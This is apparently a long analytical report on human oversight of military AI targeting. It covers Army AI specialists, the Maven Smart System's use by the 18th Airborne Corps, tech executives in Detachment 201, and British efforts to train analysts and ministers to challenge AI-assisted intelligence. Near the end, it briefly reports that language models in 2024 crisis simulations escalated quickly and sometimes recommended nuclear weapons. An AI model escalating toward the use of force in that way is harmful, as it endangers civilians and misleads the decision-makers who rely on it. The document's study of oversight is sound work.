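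The two purposes are partly compatible. A unit that will receive the software anyway is safer with an expert who understands it, and a tool is easier to use well when its faults are known. The purposes conflict when testing gives a reason to delay. An officer whose superiors want a system running by 2027 gains little from showing that it confuses cranes with launchers, and may be criticising a tool they helped to build. The Patriot case suggests that this danger is real, because tests before the war had shown the system misclassifying aircraft and the Army still did not train crews to expect it.

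The Army could solve much of this by putting the duty in writing. It could require a local test before a unit uses a new version, send the result to someone other than the person responsible for fielding the tool, and let the specialist suspend a function until the commander has reviewed the evidence. Without a written duty, whether a 49B officer acts as a check will depend on the officer's character and the commander's patience.

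### Promotion and loss to industry

The Scholars programme shows how an army can train experts and then hold back their careers. According to Fairbank, the Army recently considered seven scholars for on-time promotion to major and selected four, while more than 80 per cent of captains are normally promoted on time. He calls the result predictable rather than a statistical accident. The numbers alone are too small to establish that, because if each scholar had an 80 per cent chance of promotion, four or fewer of the seven would still be promoted about 15 per cent of the time.

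His explanation of the cause is stronger. An officer has about four and a half years between becoming a captain and facing the board that selects majors. The Scholars programme normally takes four years. The officer also needs six months of professional military education and at least a year in a "key developmental" job, such as commanding a company, for a total of at least five and a half years. Most branches do not count work at AI2C as key developmental.

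The evaluation system adds to the problem. A senior officer may give the top rating to no more than half of the people he or she rates. Graduates of other Army scholarships go to different units, but the AI scholars all go to AI2C and compete with one another for the top rating. As a result, many capable officers receive a lower rating just before the board meets.

A separate career field could help by counting AI work as career progress. But Fairbank warns against moving all the experts into it, because they would lose touch with the infantry, artillery or logistics units they understand. The July 2025 plan would have let officers build an AI career without leaving their original branches, but the first 49B officers had to apply for a transfer. Fairbank prefers the approach of the Army's logistics branch, which treats data engineering and data analysis as key jobs for captains through lieutenant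 colonels. That approach has already attracted two scholars from other branches.

Companies can offer these officers a simpler career and more money. Graduates of one Carnegie Mellon programme that scholars attend had a median starting salary of $150,000 in 2024, before bonuses and shares. The Army has spent more than $350,000 on each scholar, including pay during the degree, and the first service obligations expire in 2027. Those officers will still be eight to ten years from a military pension. The 49B obligation is three years, compared with five for the scholars, so 49B officers could leave sooner after their training. Howard Brewington, an Army official, told Morris in June 2026 that sergeants with software skills now had a career path, whereas a year earlier the Army had been losing them to industry. He gave no figures, and it is too early to know whether the new warrant officers will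 stay.

### Ageing skills and small numbers

An officer who began a two-year degree in 2026 would graduate in 2028 and owe service until 2031. Much of what the officer had learned about particular models would be out of date by then, though methods for sampling, testing and measuring error should last longer. Skills also fade if the Army posts people to unrelated jobs. Fairbank now commands a rifle company. His career requires this, and it keeps him close to the soldiers who use such tools, but it leaves him less time to practise as an engineer.

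Recruiting people with recent technology experience would help. The Army is expanding direct commissions, which bring civilians in as officers, and is looking for people with three to five years in the field. Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers* reports that most will join operational units as lieutenants or captains. They will know current tools better than most serving officers but will have to learn what a headquarters does. Fewer than 50 people a year have typically entered the Army by this route, mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains.

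Suitable candidates are scarce inside the Army too. In Fairbank's year, the Army nominated 20 officers for the Scholars programme, and Carnegie Mellon rejected 12 as academically uncompetitive. The programme's most technical track had room for ten a year but admitted three in 2021. The Marine Corps selects similarly small numbers. It chose seven people for AI fellowships in December 2025 (U.S. Marine Corps, *2026.1 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP SELECTION RESULTS*, 2025) and three more in June 2026 (U.S. Marine Corps, *FY26-2 ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE FELLOWSHIP SELECTION RESULTS*, 2026).

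By contrast, the Defense Department created more than 100,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) in the first five months of 2026, according to *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, a piece by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Testing them all would take 100 specialists about four years if each specialist tested one agent every working day. Most of those agents probably do routine office work and don't need such a test. A small corps could still be worthwhile if it started with systems that influence the use of force and shared each result with every unit that has the same software.

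### Trusting the specialist instead

Operators may also stop checking because an expert has approved the system. When Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft exercise to West Point cadets, the cadets changed their answers more often if the text described the aid as extensively tested and trained. That description contained no information about the picture in front of them. A notice that a 49B officer has approved the software could affect our analyst in the same way, and the officer's rank and degree would make it more persuasive.

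Such trust is partly justified. An analyst should rely more on software that an expert has tested on imagery of her own region, and specialists are there to spare everyone else that work. But she is wrong to treat a finding about 1,000 labels as a judgement on the one she is about to forward. The specialist can make this mistake less likely by giving her a short list of the scenes in which the software failed, the test date and the version tested, instead of a certificate. She would then know that the approval does not cover a lorry at a farm, or any label produced since last night's update.

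## Technical specialists inside an operational headquarters: the 18th Airborne Corps and Maven

The Army's 49B officers have barely started, but one US headquarters has had engineers from private companies working beside its soldiers for several years. The 18th Airborne Corps, which the Army sends at short notice to crises abroad, helped develop the Maven Smart System by using it in repeated exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) gives the fullest public account of this work. Probasco's team at CSET and Johns Hopkins University interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise.

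### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone imagery automatically. It led to the Maven Smart System, a software platform whose main developer is the data-analytics company Palantir. In 2024 US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

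Maven's computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst reviews the label. If she accepts it, the software can list the aircraft or launchers that could hit the target and compare them by time, distance and fuel. It then sends the strike request to the people who must approve it and the order to the unit that will fire. It can also store the damage assessment. Newer versions include large language models, so users can ask questions about the data in ordinary language.

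Staff used to do this work across eight or nine systems, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, estimated that they spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. A single screen could help our analyst by making last week's picture of the lorry easier to find, but it also means that fewer people handle a wrong label between the yellow box and the launcher.

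### Who sat where

The corps developed its use of Maven in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. In the summer of 2020, at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, the software scanned satellite images and suggested a target. Soldiers confirmed that it was a decommissioned tank, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Exercises began with basic simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

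| Who, and where they worked | Part in finding and correcting faults |
|---|---|
| Soldiers in the corps' targeting cell | Used the system, reported what failed and sometimes switched algorithms off |
| Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the officer who led the corps' use of AI for artillery | Set the goals and put soldiers in touch with developers |
| Company field engineers, beside the soldiers in exercises and on deployments abroad | Taught people to use the system and collected their complaints |
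| ECS Federal, the contractor that coordinated the software companies | Brought in companies and dropped others |
| MORSE Corporation, a testing contractor | Set up continuous testing of the software |
| Colonel Cukor, at the Pentagon | Arranged contracts flexible enough to change direction |

At least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees said as many as 70 did. Probasco gives much of the credit to a few leaders, including O'Callaghan and Cukor, who understood military operations, AI and government contracting. Few officers understand all three, so another headquarters could hire the same engineers and still get less from them.

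### How faults were reported and fixed

Development ran in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan set goals, companies changed the software, soldiers tried it in an exercise, and their feedback shaped the next round. Sometimes the programme gave two or more companies the same task, such as recognising objects in images, and compared their results.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they thought it could do better and went to the developers, who improved its performance across different conditions. Under the conventional process that Ding blamed for the McCain's steering controls, the developers might not have addressed the complaint until the next contract.

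Some soldiers at first dismissed AI for artillery as useless but changed their minds with experience. Operators later switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, which Probasco calls "justified skepticism". This looks like calibrated reliance, but she does not report how many wrong labels the operators accepted, or how many real targets they missed with the algorithms off.

The engineers may be only part of the reason for this caution. In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. US officials said its accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in some conditions, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Soldiers who used it therefore had constant practice at catching its mistakes, like the Berlin students who experienced failures in training. CSIS reports that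 Maven has since improved dramatically. People who start on the better version will see fewer mistakes and may never develop the same habit of checking it.

How commanders judged the project also affected which faults received attention. General Michael Kurilla, who led the corps, assessed progress by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets. Staff complain about a confusing menu because it slows them down, but if the software labels a crane a "launcher" and the analyst accepts the label, the work isn't delayed and the error can go unreported.

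### Twenty people against 2,000

The best-known claim about the corps is that about 20 people in its targeting cell, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The earlier cell handled urgent targets, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

The comparison is about speed and staffing. Probasco does not define "performance", give a source for either number or explain how anyone compared the two cells. The corps shared data from Maven with her team under a formal agreement, so the claim may come from the corps' own records, but outsiders cannot check it.

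The ratio of 100 to one probably overstates the saving. The 20 people all worked in the cell, whereas the 2,000 seem to include staff who supported the earlier cell. A like-for-like count would add the engineers, the network contractors and the people who prepared the data to the 20. The corps also achieved its result in exercises, while the earlier cell worked in a war, against an enemy that had strong reasons to hide.

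Later writers have overstated the claim. Kahn and colleagues write that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100, but that figure is the ratio of staff, not of time. CSIS repeats the comparison and asserts that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", because people can validate the AI's labels. But Skitka's students showed that people who can check an answer do not always check it well.

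The comparison does not show how many wrong recommendations the 20 people caught. Army leaders hoped that units using Maven would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. At that rate, a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If each check took five minutes, the cell could check at most 240 of the 1,000 decisions, and only if its members did nothing else.

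The claim also leaves out what the headquarters could do without the software. If the old way of working took 100 times as many people, 20 people could do about 1 per cent of the work with the system switched off. The headquarters would have lost the ability to do the job by hand, even if every analyst in the cell could pass an unaided test.

### From one corps to 100,000 users

In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations around the world (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users. A senior official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

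In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable, long-term funding. *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax, reports that he also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's AI office and future contracting to the Army.

Parts of the corps' model have survived. The corps still runs Scarlet Dragon several times a year. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that operational staff are still changing how they use the software. The Army has also sent software developers to operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, one of its main testbeds for new technology.

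There is little sign that the typical new user has an engineer nearby. One engineer for every 100 users would mean 1,000 engineers, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published how many work with units. Some users now learn Maven in a classroom, including a National Guard Bureau officer shown in a photograph published by DefenseScoop. A class can teach the menus, but the instructor will not be there to hear from users when the weather changes six months later.

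As Maven spreads to many users, developers who correct an algorithm for bad weather can send the new version to everyone, but soldiers' experience of when to distrust it stays with them unless somebody writes it down. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned" in the wider effort to connect the services' command systems, of which Maven is now a central part. The Pentagon's inspector general had praised the management of Maven's contracts in 2022, but recommended that the team document its methods so that others could use them.

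### The war with Iran

CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, ten times what had been possible before. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These figures show that Maven can support a large campaign, but like the comparison of 20 with 2,000, they are measures of output that don't include errors.

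The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Media reports said the first day's targets included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex, and Iran said the attack killed 168 children. The public record does not show whether Maven played any part in selecting the building, so the strike is not evidence about the software or its operators.

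Technical expertise cannot catch every error. If a target list relies on an old record of what a building is for, the image software may be working perfectly, and an engineer in the headquarters would see no fault to correct. An analyst who knows the district, or one who has time to look at recent pictures, is the most likely to object.

### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the Army brought in technologists a different way, by commissioning four current or former technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. Three more joined in June 2026, and the Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit*.

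Members of Detachment 201 mostly advise senior leaders. They owe at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and may work remotely (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*). Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said they had also embedded with units to learn their problems and helped plan the deployment of software developers. But the detachment is a poor substitute for the engineers at Fort Liberty, because someone who serves 14 days a year cannot notice that an algorithm has become worse since last week.

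Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq veteran quoted in El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026), argues that commissioning the executives instead of hiring them as technical advisers has serious implications for ethics and public trust. Miller replied that units respond differently to somebody in uniform. He is probably right, but units would also give more weight to bad advice from an adviser in uniform.

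The most serious criticism concerns conflicts of interest, because several executives kept jobs at companies that sell to the Pentagon. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com report based on nearly two dozen interviews, found strong support for bringing technical experts into the military but "virtually no systemic oversight" of possible conflicts. The Army responded that the officers would not make purchasing decisions. In July 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk.

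By June 2026 the Army was describing stricter rules. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that members must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests. They must also disclose their finances confidentially and stay out of vendor selection, and lawyers review each task.

These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, but they also prevent the Army from using Sankar, whose company builds Maven, on the subject he knows best. Miller said that Sankar could not work on AI programmes as a reservist, though he had been very helpful on managing talent. The rules do less to limit indirect influence. An executive who never discusses a contract can still persuade generals to rely more heavily on AI, and his company may benefit later.

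### What embedding offers, and what it risks

An engineer at the next desk knows which developer to call about a mislabelled crane, and may tell our analyst things that aren't in any manual, such as that the model was trained on few pictures of farms. The corps' experience makes both benefits plausible, and Palantir's engineers told Probasco that working closely with soldiers had made their changes faster and more effective. But the engineers were assessing their own work, and nobody has compared the corps with a similar headquarters that had the software and no engineers.

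Palantir has a financial interest in keeping Maven in use. Its 2024 contract was worth up to $480 million, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. The field engineers who taught soldiers to use the system were often also the people best placed to tell them when to switch it off. Even an honest engineer who has spent a year improving a product will tend to see its faults as nearly fixed.

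Probasco concludes that it is inaccurate to presume that the companies were only in it for the money. Her main evidence is that some worked before they had a signed contract or accepted a loss, and that employees spoke of their pride in helping the soldiers. Her conclusion seems fair to the employees, but a company may also accept an early loss to win a larger contract. Palantir began as a subcontractor and now supplies the military's main AI platform.

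A vendor also has reasons to correct mistakes, particularly if a competitor might replace it. The corps' early contracts kept replacement possible. The threat is weaker now that Maven has long-term funding and has replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026).

Those older systems were slow and awkward, but they gave staff other places to check an answer. Within Maven an analyst can still compare a drone picture with a radar image, which gives her some independent evidence. The two images stop being independent checks if the fault lies in the platform itself, for instance in how it matches them to the same location.

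A unit can also come to depend on its engineers, and its analysts then get less practice at judging labels themselves. The Pentagon can likewise come to depend on a supplier. Maven's language tools relied on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Replacing the model takes engineers time, and users then have to learn the new model's mistakes.

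Responsibility also becomes harder to trace. According to Newsmax, Palantir says its software does not make lethal decisions and people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. But suppose the analyst doubts the label on the lorry, and the engineer assures her that yesterday's update fixed the problem with cranes. She forwards the target and an officer approves it. The officer is formally responsible, although the decision depended on a remark by a contractor outside the chain of command. An investigator could reconstruct what happened only if somebody had recorded the update, the analyst's doubt and the engineer's answer.

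### Government specialists and independent testers

One reply to these objections is to embed government specialists. A 49B officer or a software warrant officer does not work for a company that profits from selling the tool, and can stay with a unit when a contract ends. Government specialists could also take over deciding whether a function is fit to use, while company engineers continue to repair it.

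However, public employment does not guarantee independence. O'Callaghan was a serving officer, and he led the team developing the system his soldiers were judging. Colleagues praised his knowledge of AI's limits, and his openness seems to have encouraged criticism. Another officer whose career depended on the project might have discouraged it.

Independent testing addresses that problem better. The programme hired MORSE to set up continuous testing alongside development, so the companies writing the algorithms were not the only ones assessing them. But MORSE was still a contractor within the same programme, and its results are not public. A tester would be more independent if it reported to an office with no stake in Maven's adoption. It would also need to test soldiers and software together, since a test of the algorithm alone cannot show whether an analyst catches its errors.

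CSET recommends that units share performance data with outside testers and data scientists, and keep a record of software flaws and users' mistakes. Such a record is also the most practical way to share the corps' experience with 100,000 people. An analyst in a National Guard headquarters may never meet a Palantir engineer, but she could search the record before she forwards the detection of the lorry and find that another unit had reported the same mistake with a crane. The record would be useful only if units reported their own errors, even when a report made a popular system look bad.

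## Analysts and political leaders: training them to challenge AI-assisted intelligence

The analyst in the lorry example can open last week's picture and check for herself, but a minister deciding whether to use force usually cannot. Several people will have summarised the finding before it reaches the minister, who may not know that software produced it. Training therefore has to reach both the analysts who judge the software's output and the leaders who judge what the analysts tell them.

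*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how British analysts should pass AI-assisted findings to ministers and senior officials. The researchers did the work for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned it.

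### From a label to a sentence in a briefing

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a hostile state has moved missile launchers towards a border. Software scans images of 1,000 lorries in the area and labels 20 as launchers. In tests, it recognised 90 per cent of launchers and mislabelled 2 per cent of ordinary lorries. Since nearly all the traffic is ordinary lorries, the software is right about 98 per cent of the time. But with a 2 per cent error rate on ordinary lorries, it would label about 20 of the 1,000 as launchers even if none were.

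In Britain, all-source analysts combine such output with other intelligence and write the assessment. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts simplify the technical information in steps. They would start with several measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, and reduce them to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time. They would then combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence and use it to help choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, a standard British scale on which "likely" means 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent.

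The invented launcher finding might travel like this:

| Who | What reaches them | What may be missing by then |
|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | 20 labelled images and the software's test results | Whether the tests included farms like those near the border |
| All-source analyst | A report that software with 98 per cent accuracy and a good record has found 20 launchers | The rate of false labels and the number of lorries searched |
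| Official who prepares the briefing | One confidence rating, plus a second satellite pass that agrees | The fact that the same software read both sets of images |
| Minister | A sentence saying that launchers are almost certainly near the border | Any sign that the judgement depends on software |

Most of the damage occurs in the second row. The false-label rate and the number of lorries were enough to show that the finding was nearly worthless, but a single accuracy figure does not show either. A good record does not help much either, because a model can be consistent and still confuse cranes with launchers. The record also has to be recent. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91 per cent of cases.

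The second satellite pass adds little evidence, though it looks like corroboration. Hughes and colleagues warn of a similar loop, in which a biased model influences what data an agency collects next, and the model's confidence then rises when it analyses that data.

Even before AI, caveats disappeared on the way to ministers. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons found that several key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the evidence. Sending ministers all the technical detail would not solve this, however. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry heard that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs.

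An analyst might help a minister more by adding one sentence to an assessment than by listing error rates. The analyst could write that the judgement rests mainly on image-recognition software, and that if the software is mislabelling farm vehicles, there is no other evidence of launchers. A minister with no technical training could then ask whether anyone has checked for that mistake.

Participants in the Turing Institute's research generally thought that most final reports need only state that AI was used, if they mention it at all, because the analyst has already taken its limits into account. This division of labour is sensible as long as analysts do this, but it means their superiors are unlikely to notice if an analyst overlooks those limits.

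### What analysts need to know

In 2022 the Turing Institute published *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis*, a report on how analysts treat the output of machine learning, based on consultations with people in the field. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the researchers found that how analysts handle an output depends heavily on context, including urgency and the analyst's experience of the model's past performance.

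The researchers recommended that agencies involve analysts in testing models, fit explanations to each person's expertise and offer data science as a support service. They also wanted analysts to understand measures such as precision, the share of the software's launcher labels that are correct. Analysts also need to know that precision falls when real launchers are rare, so a figure from a test with many launchers is a poor guide to precision on a border with few.

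Analysts may also trust an AI system because their colleagues do. *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (2022) found that trust in an AI system often depends on how other people develop it or use its outputs. If a respected colleague has used the launcher labels in her report, the next analyst may assume that she checked them, but she may also have relied on someone else to do so.

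The way AI recommendations are presented can affect whether people accept them. In an American study published by the National Intelligence University (2023), people who considered themselves non-experts accepted an AI agent's recommendations significantly more often if these looked different each time, although the change in appearance gave them no better reason to agree. The recommendations were about user interface settings, not intelligence, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with a warning of war.

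Hughes and colleagues recommended that Britain's Intelligence Assessment Academy work out what training new and existing analysts need. They wanted analysts to practise questioning models in simulations to learn when a model is useful. Two years later, *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026) argued that many analysts still did not understand what such tools do or which tasks the tools suit. The essay relies mainly on three earlier publications rather than a survey of analysts, so it does not measure how much training agencies now provide.

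Ellison wants analysts to be able to answer three sets of questions without learning to build or run the software:

1. What kind of question can the tool answer, and is it the question the decision-maker has asked? Software that recognises launchers does not reveal why a state has moved them.
2. What data did developers train it on, and how similar are those data to the present case? A model trained on military parades may do badly on farms.
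3. What does the output represent? It could be a description, a prediction, a classification or evidence of a cause, and each has different weaknesses.

The answers can change what the analyst writes. In the launcher example, she would also need to ask how many launchers the software would label if none were there.

### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

Hughes and colleagues interviewed and held focus groups with 30 analysts and officials. They also ran an exercise with an election-security scenario, in which 16 senior officials from across government had to make decisions using fictitious results from a machine-learning classifier.

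The officials scrutinised these results much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify an event than to determine its cause. Every participant was uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted corroboration from sources that people could interpret. They regarded the AI's finding as a reason to investigate, but not as a sufficient basis for a high-stakes decision.

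This looks more like the caution of the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* than like automation bias. However, the officials knew that the exercise was about AI and that researchers were watching them. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that being observed may have changed their behaviour. A minister reading a fluent paragraph that does not mention AI would not have these reasons to be careful.

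Officials with technical knowledge also led the conversation during the exercise, and others were left out of parts of it. One participant, who admitted knowing very little about AI, said "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". In a real crisis, such a person may know the most about the country concerned and be the best placed to say that the finding makes no sense.

Hughes and colleagues recorded what made the officials feel confident but did not report whether the officials could tell a sound AI finding from an unsound one. The exercise is therefore better evidence of what leaders want than of what would improve their decisions.

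### A short briefing before the decision

The officials wanted access to an expert. The report recommends short, optional briefings immediately before meetings in which an important decision depends on AI-assisted intelligence. At these briefings, government scientific advisers would help explain the model's limits, and leaders would have time to consider the confidence ratings. Leaders and their staff would also receive basic training in AI. A formal accreditation programme would check that each model met minimum standards, and anyone who asked could see more technical detail.

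The main advantage of the briefings is that ministers hear the information shortly before they need it. A minister may have forgotten most of a course taken last year, but can immediately use a warning that the software mislabels farm vehicles. The expert can also discuss the specific system that produced the finding rather than AI in general.

Making the briefings optional is a weakness. Leaders who already doubt the software will probably attend, while those who trust it may see no reason to. Somebody also has to recognise that the decision depends on AI, and in the launcher example that information had been lost before the briefing stage. A better rule might require a briefing whenever a judgement could not be supported without the software's output. Such cases should be rare enough for a minister to spare 15 minutes for each briefing.

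The report suggests that briefings may become unnecessary as leaders grow more comfortable with AI. Comfort is the wrong test, because leaders can become comfortable through familiarity alone, and they may need briefings more once they have stopped asking questions. The recommended training has a similar problem, since its stated purpose is to build leaders' trust in assessments that use AI, when it should build trust only in those that deserve it.

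An expert can also make a finding seem more certain than it is. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes research on experts who used technology to depict the future for the public. When the experts embraced the technology fully and showed its results directly, the future looked so certain that people no longer saw a need for expert guidance. The research was not about intelligence, but a persuasive adviser who shows a minister a clean map of 20 launchers could have the same effect.

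Ellison also argues that analysts cannot hand responsibility for understanding AI to specialists, because specialists may have financial or professional reasons to protect the tool's reputation. A briefer from the team that built the launcher software would have the same conflict of interest as Palantir's field engineers, so an independent tester would be a safer choice.

### A duty to speak up

Training may still not be enough. An analyst who knows why the 20 labels are doubtful has to tell her superiors, perhaps after they have told the minister that the launchers are there. The course may also have made her overconfident. If her colleagues all accept the finding, she may begin to think her doubts are foolish. So there is also a case for changing institutions so that people expect findings to be challenged and have a way to challenge them.

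Sir John Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry reported in July 2016 on Britain's part in the 2003 war. Officials who studied the report concluded that government had been prone to groupthink, in which people conform so closely that their decisions become irrational. In the Civil Service's *Learning from Chilcot* (2016), the official who set up a team to apply the lessons asked whether government questioned its own analysis strongly enough and let staff challenge received wisdom. The answer was often "not really" or "not always".

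One product was the Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for officials who plan and run military operations. Its main part is a ten-part checklist, from why Britain should care to whether the policy is working. In the section on analysis, officials have to ask what their evidence is and whether anyone outside has challenged their assumptions. They should also ask whether sources are telling people what they want to hear, and whether a decision depends on one or two pieces of analysis that must be especially robust.

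The last question suits AI-assisted intelligence well. An official who asked it about the launchers would find that almost everything else depended on the image labels.

The Ministry of Defence told its staff that inviting and offering challenge was "not optional", and that everyone can challenge as long as they address the issue and not the person. A stated duty gives a junior analyst some protection, because she can say she is following the rules. But the ministry also told staff to keep the challenge short and choose their moment, so nervous staff can always put it off by deciding that the time is not right.

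Peter Roberts, a military scientist at the Royal United Services Institute, wrote in *Virtuous Decision-Making in War* that the handbook "merely scratches the surface" of a peculiarly British record of poor decisions. Chilcot put more weight on character. He urged senior officials to "take their courage in both hands" and challenge ministers, as Foster (2016) reported in *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants*. Officials cannot get that courage from a handbook, but ministers can reduce the need for it by thanking people who bring them bad news.

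### Red teams, challenge offices and role-play

A red team is a group assigned to challenge a plan or finding. The Ministry of Defence's think tank produced the third edition of the ministry's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021), which covers techniques for countering bias in decisions. In AI development, red teaming instead means probing a model for harmful outputs. Testing the launcher software that way might expose a weakness, but someone would still have to examine the conclusion analysts had drawn from the software.

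A red team given the launcher assessment could begin by assuming that the software is wrong. It would examine the 20 images itself and look for other signs that real launchers should produce, such as fuel lorries, crews or radio traffic. It might then find the farm and the roof beams. This requires people who can read imagery, so a red team cannot replace the skills that analysts lose when software does their work.

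Britain's defence ministry has a permanent unit for this purpose, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge (SONAC). The ministry called it "the main bulwark of critical thinking" in its *Announcement of new Director appointed to the Secretary of State's Office*. By November 2023, a core team of about 25 had run almost 40 formal red-team exercises in two and a half years, according to the Civil Service's *Skills* (2023). The office had also co-funded a training pack on challenge with the Foreign Office.

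SONAC has kept its staff but changed its leadership. In July 2025 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that there were no plans to abolish the office and that it had about 30 staff, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2025). Malcolm Chalmers, the new Head of Review and Challenge, would oversee its work without managing its staff. Pollard said Chalmers was not a direct replacement for SONAC's director but would have many of the same responsibilities.

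Such an office can be ignored if it is too far from the minister, but if it is too close, its members may start to protect the policies they are supposed to challenge. SONAC reports to the defence secretary, so it has access but also works for someone with policies to defend. Other parts of the ministry provide some balance. Defence Intelligence, for example, supplies information that can rebut SONAC's own papers.

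Role-play can prepare leaders before a crisis. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players act as Chinese and American leaders and decide how to use new AI capabilities. Designers could adapt such a game to decisions about using force and give players an AI-assisted report that turns out to be wrong. A minister who mistakenly orders a simulated strike on 20 farm lorries may remember it longer than a lecture. But players expect a trick in a game, which leaders rarely do in a real briefing.

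Software might also do some of the challenging. An American intelligence research agency has been developing a generative AI system called REASON to criticise analysts' draft reports and suggest evidence they have overlooked. It could be useful when no red team is available. However, two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and analysts could then mistake their agreement for confirmation. A model may also have its own bias. In crisis simulations published in 2024, language models escalated quickly and in some cases recommended using nuclear weapons.

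### Team B and the danger of a one-sided challenge

The best-known exercise in competitive intelligence shows that organised challenge can mislead. In 1976 the CIA let outside experts, known as Team B, examine the evidence behind its estimates of Soviet strategic power. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet aims. The organisers chose the panel's members from people known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

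Team B's report was therefore more alarming. The panel projected that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that such a system might exist anyway. A claim can't be disproved if a lack of evidence supports it as well as evidence does.

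The CIA later raised its estimates, although Team B may not have been the only reason. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency had overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. If Team B influenced those forecasts, it probably made them less accurate.

Challengers have also been right. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment disputed the CIA's estimate of the share of the Soviet economy spent on defence, and the CIA's estimate proved inaccurate. Both sets of challengers thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet effort, so neither their method nor their general outlook explains why one group was right and the other wrong.

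Before the Iraq war, a Pentagon office under Douglas Feith produced its own account of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Feith defended this as healthy criticism of the CIA. Senator Carl Levin accused the office of manipulating intelligence to support the administration's preferred policy. A challenge from officials who know what their leaders want to hear can strengthen groupthink while appearing to oppose it.

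With AI, the same fault could bias a red team for or against the software. A team of people who dislike the software would find reasons to reject every label, including correct ones, while a team chosen by its developers might explain away every mistake. An agency could reduce the risk by including people who expect different answers and having them state in advance what evidence would change their minds. It would then have to check who was right. Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament in which 1,300 civil servants answered strategic questions, shows that officials will make predictions that can later be checked against events.

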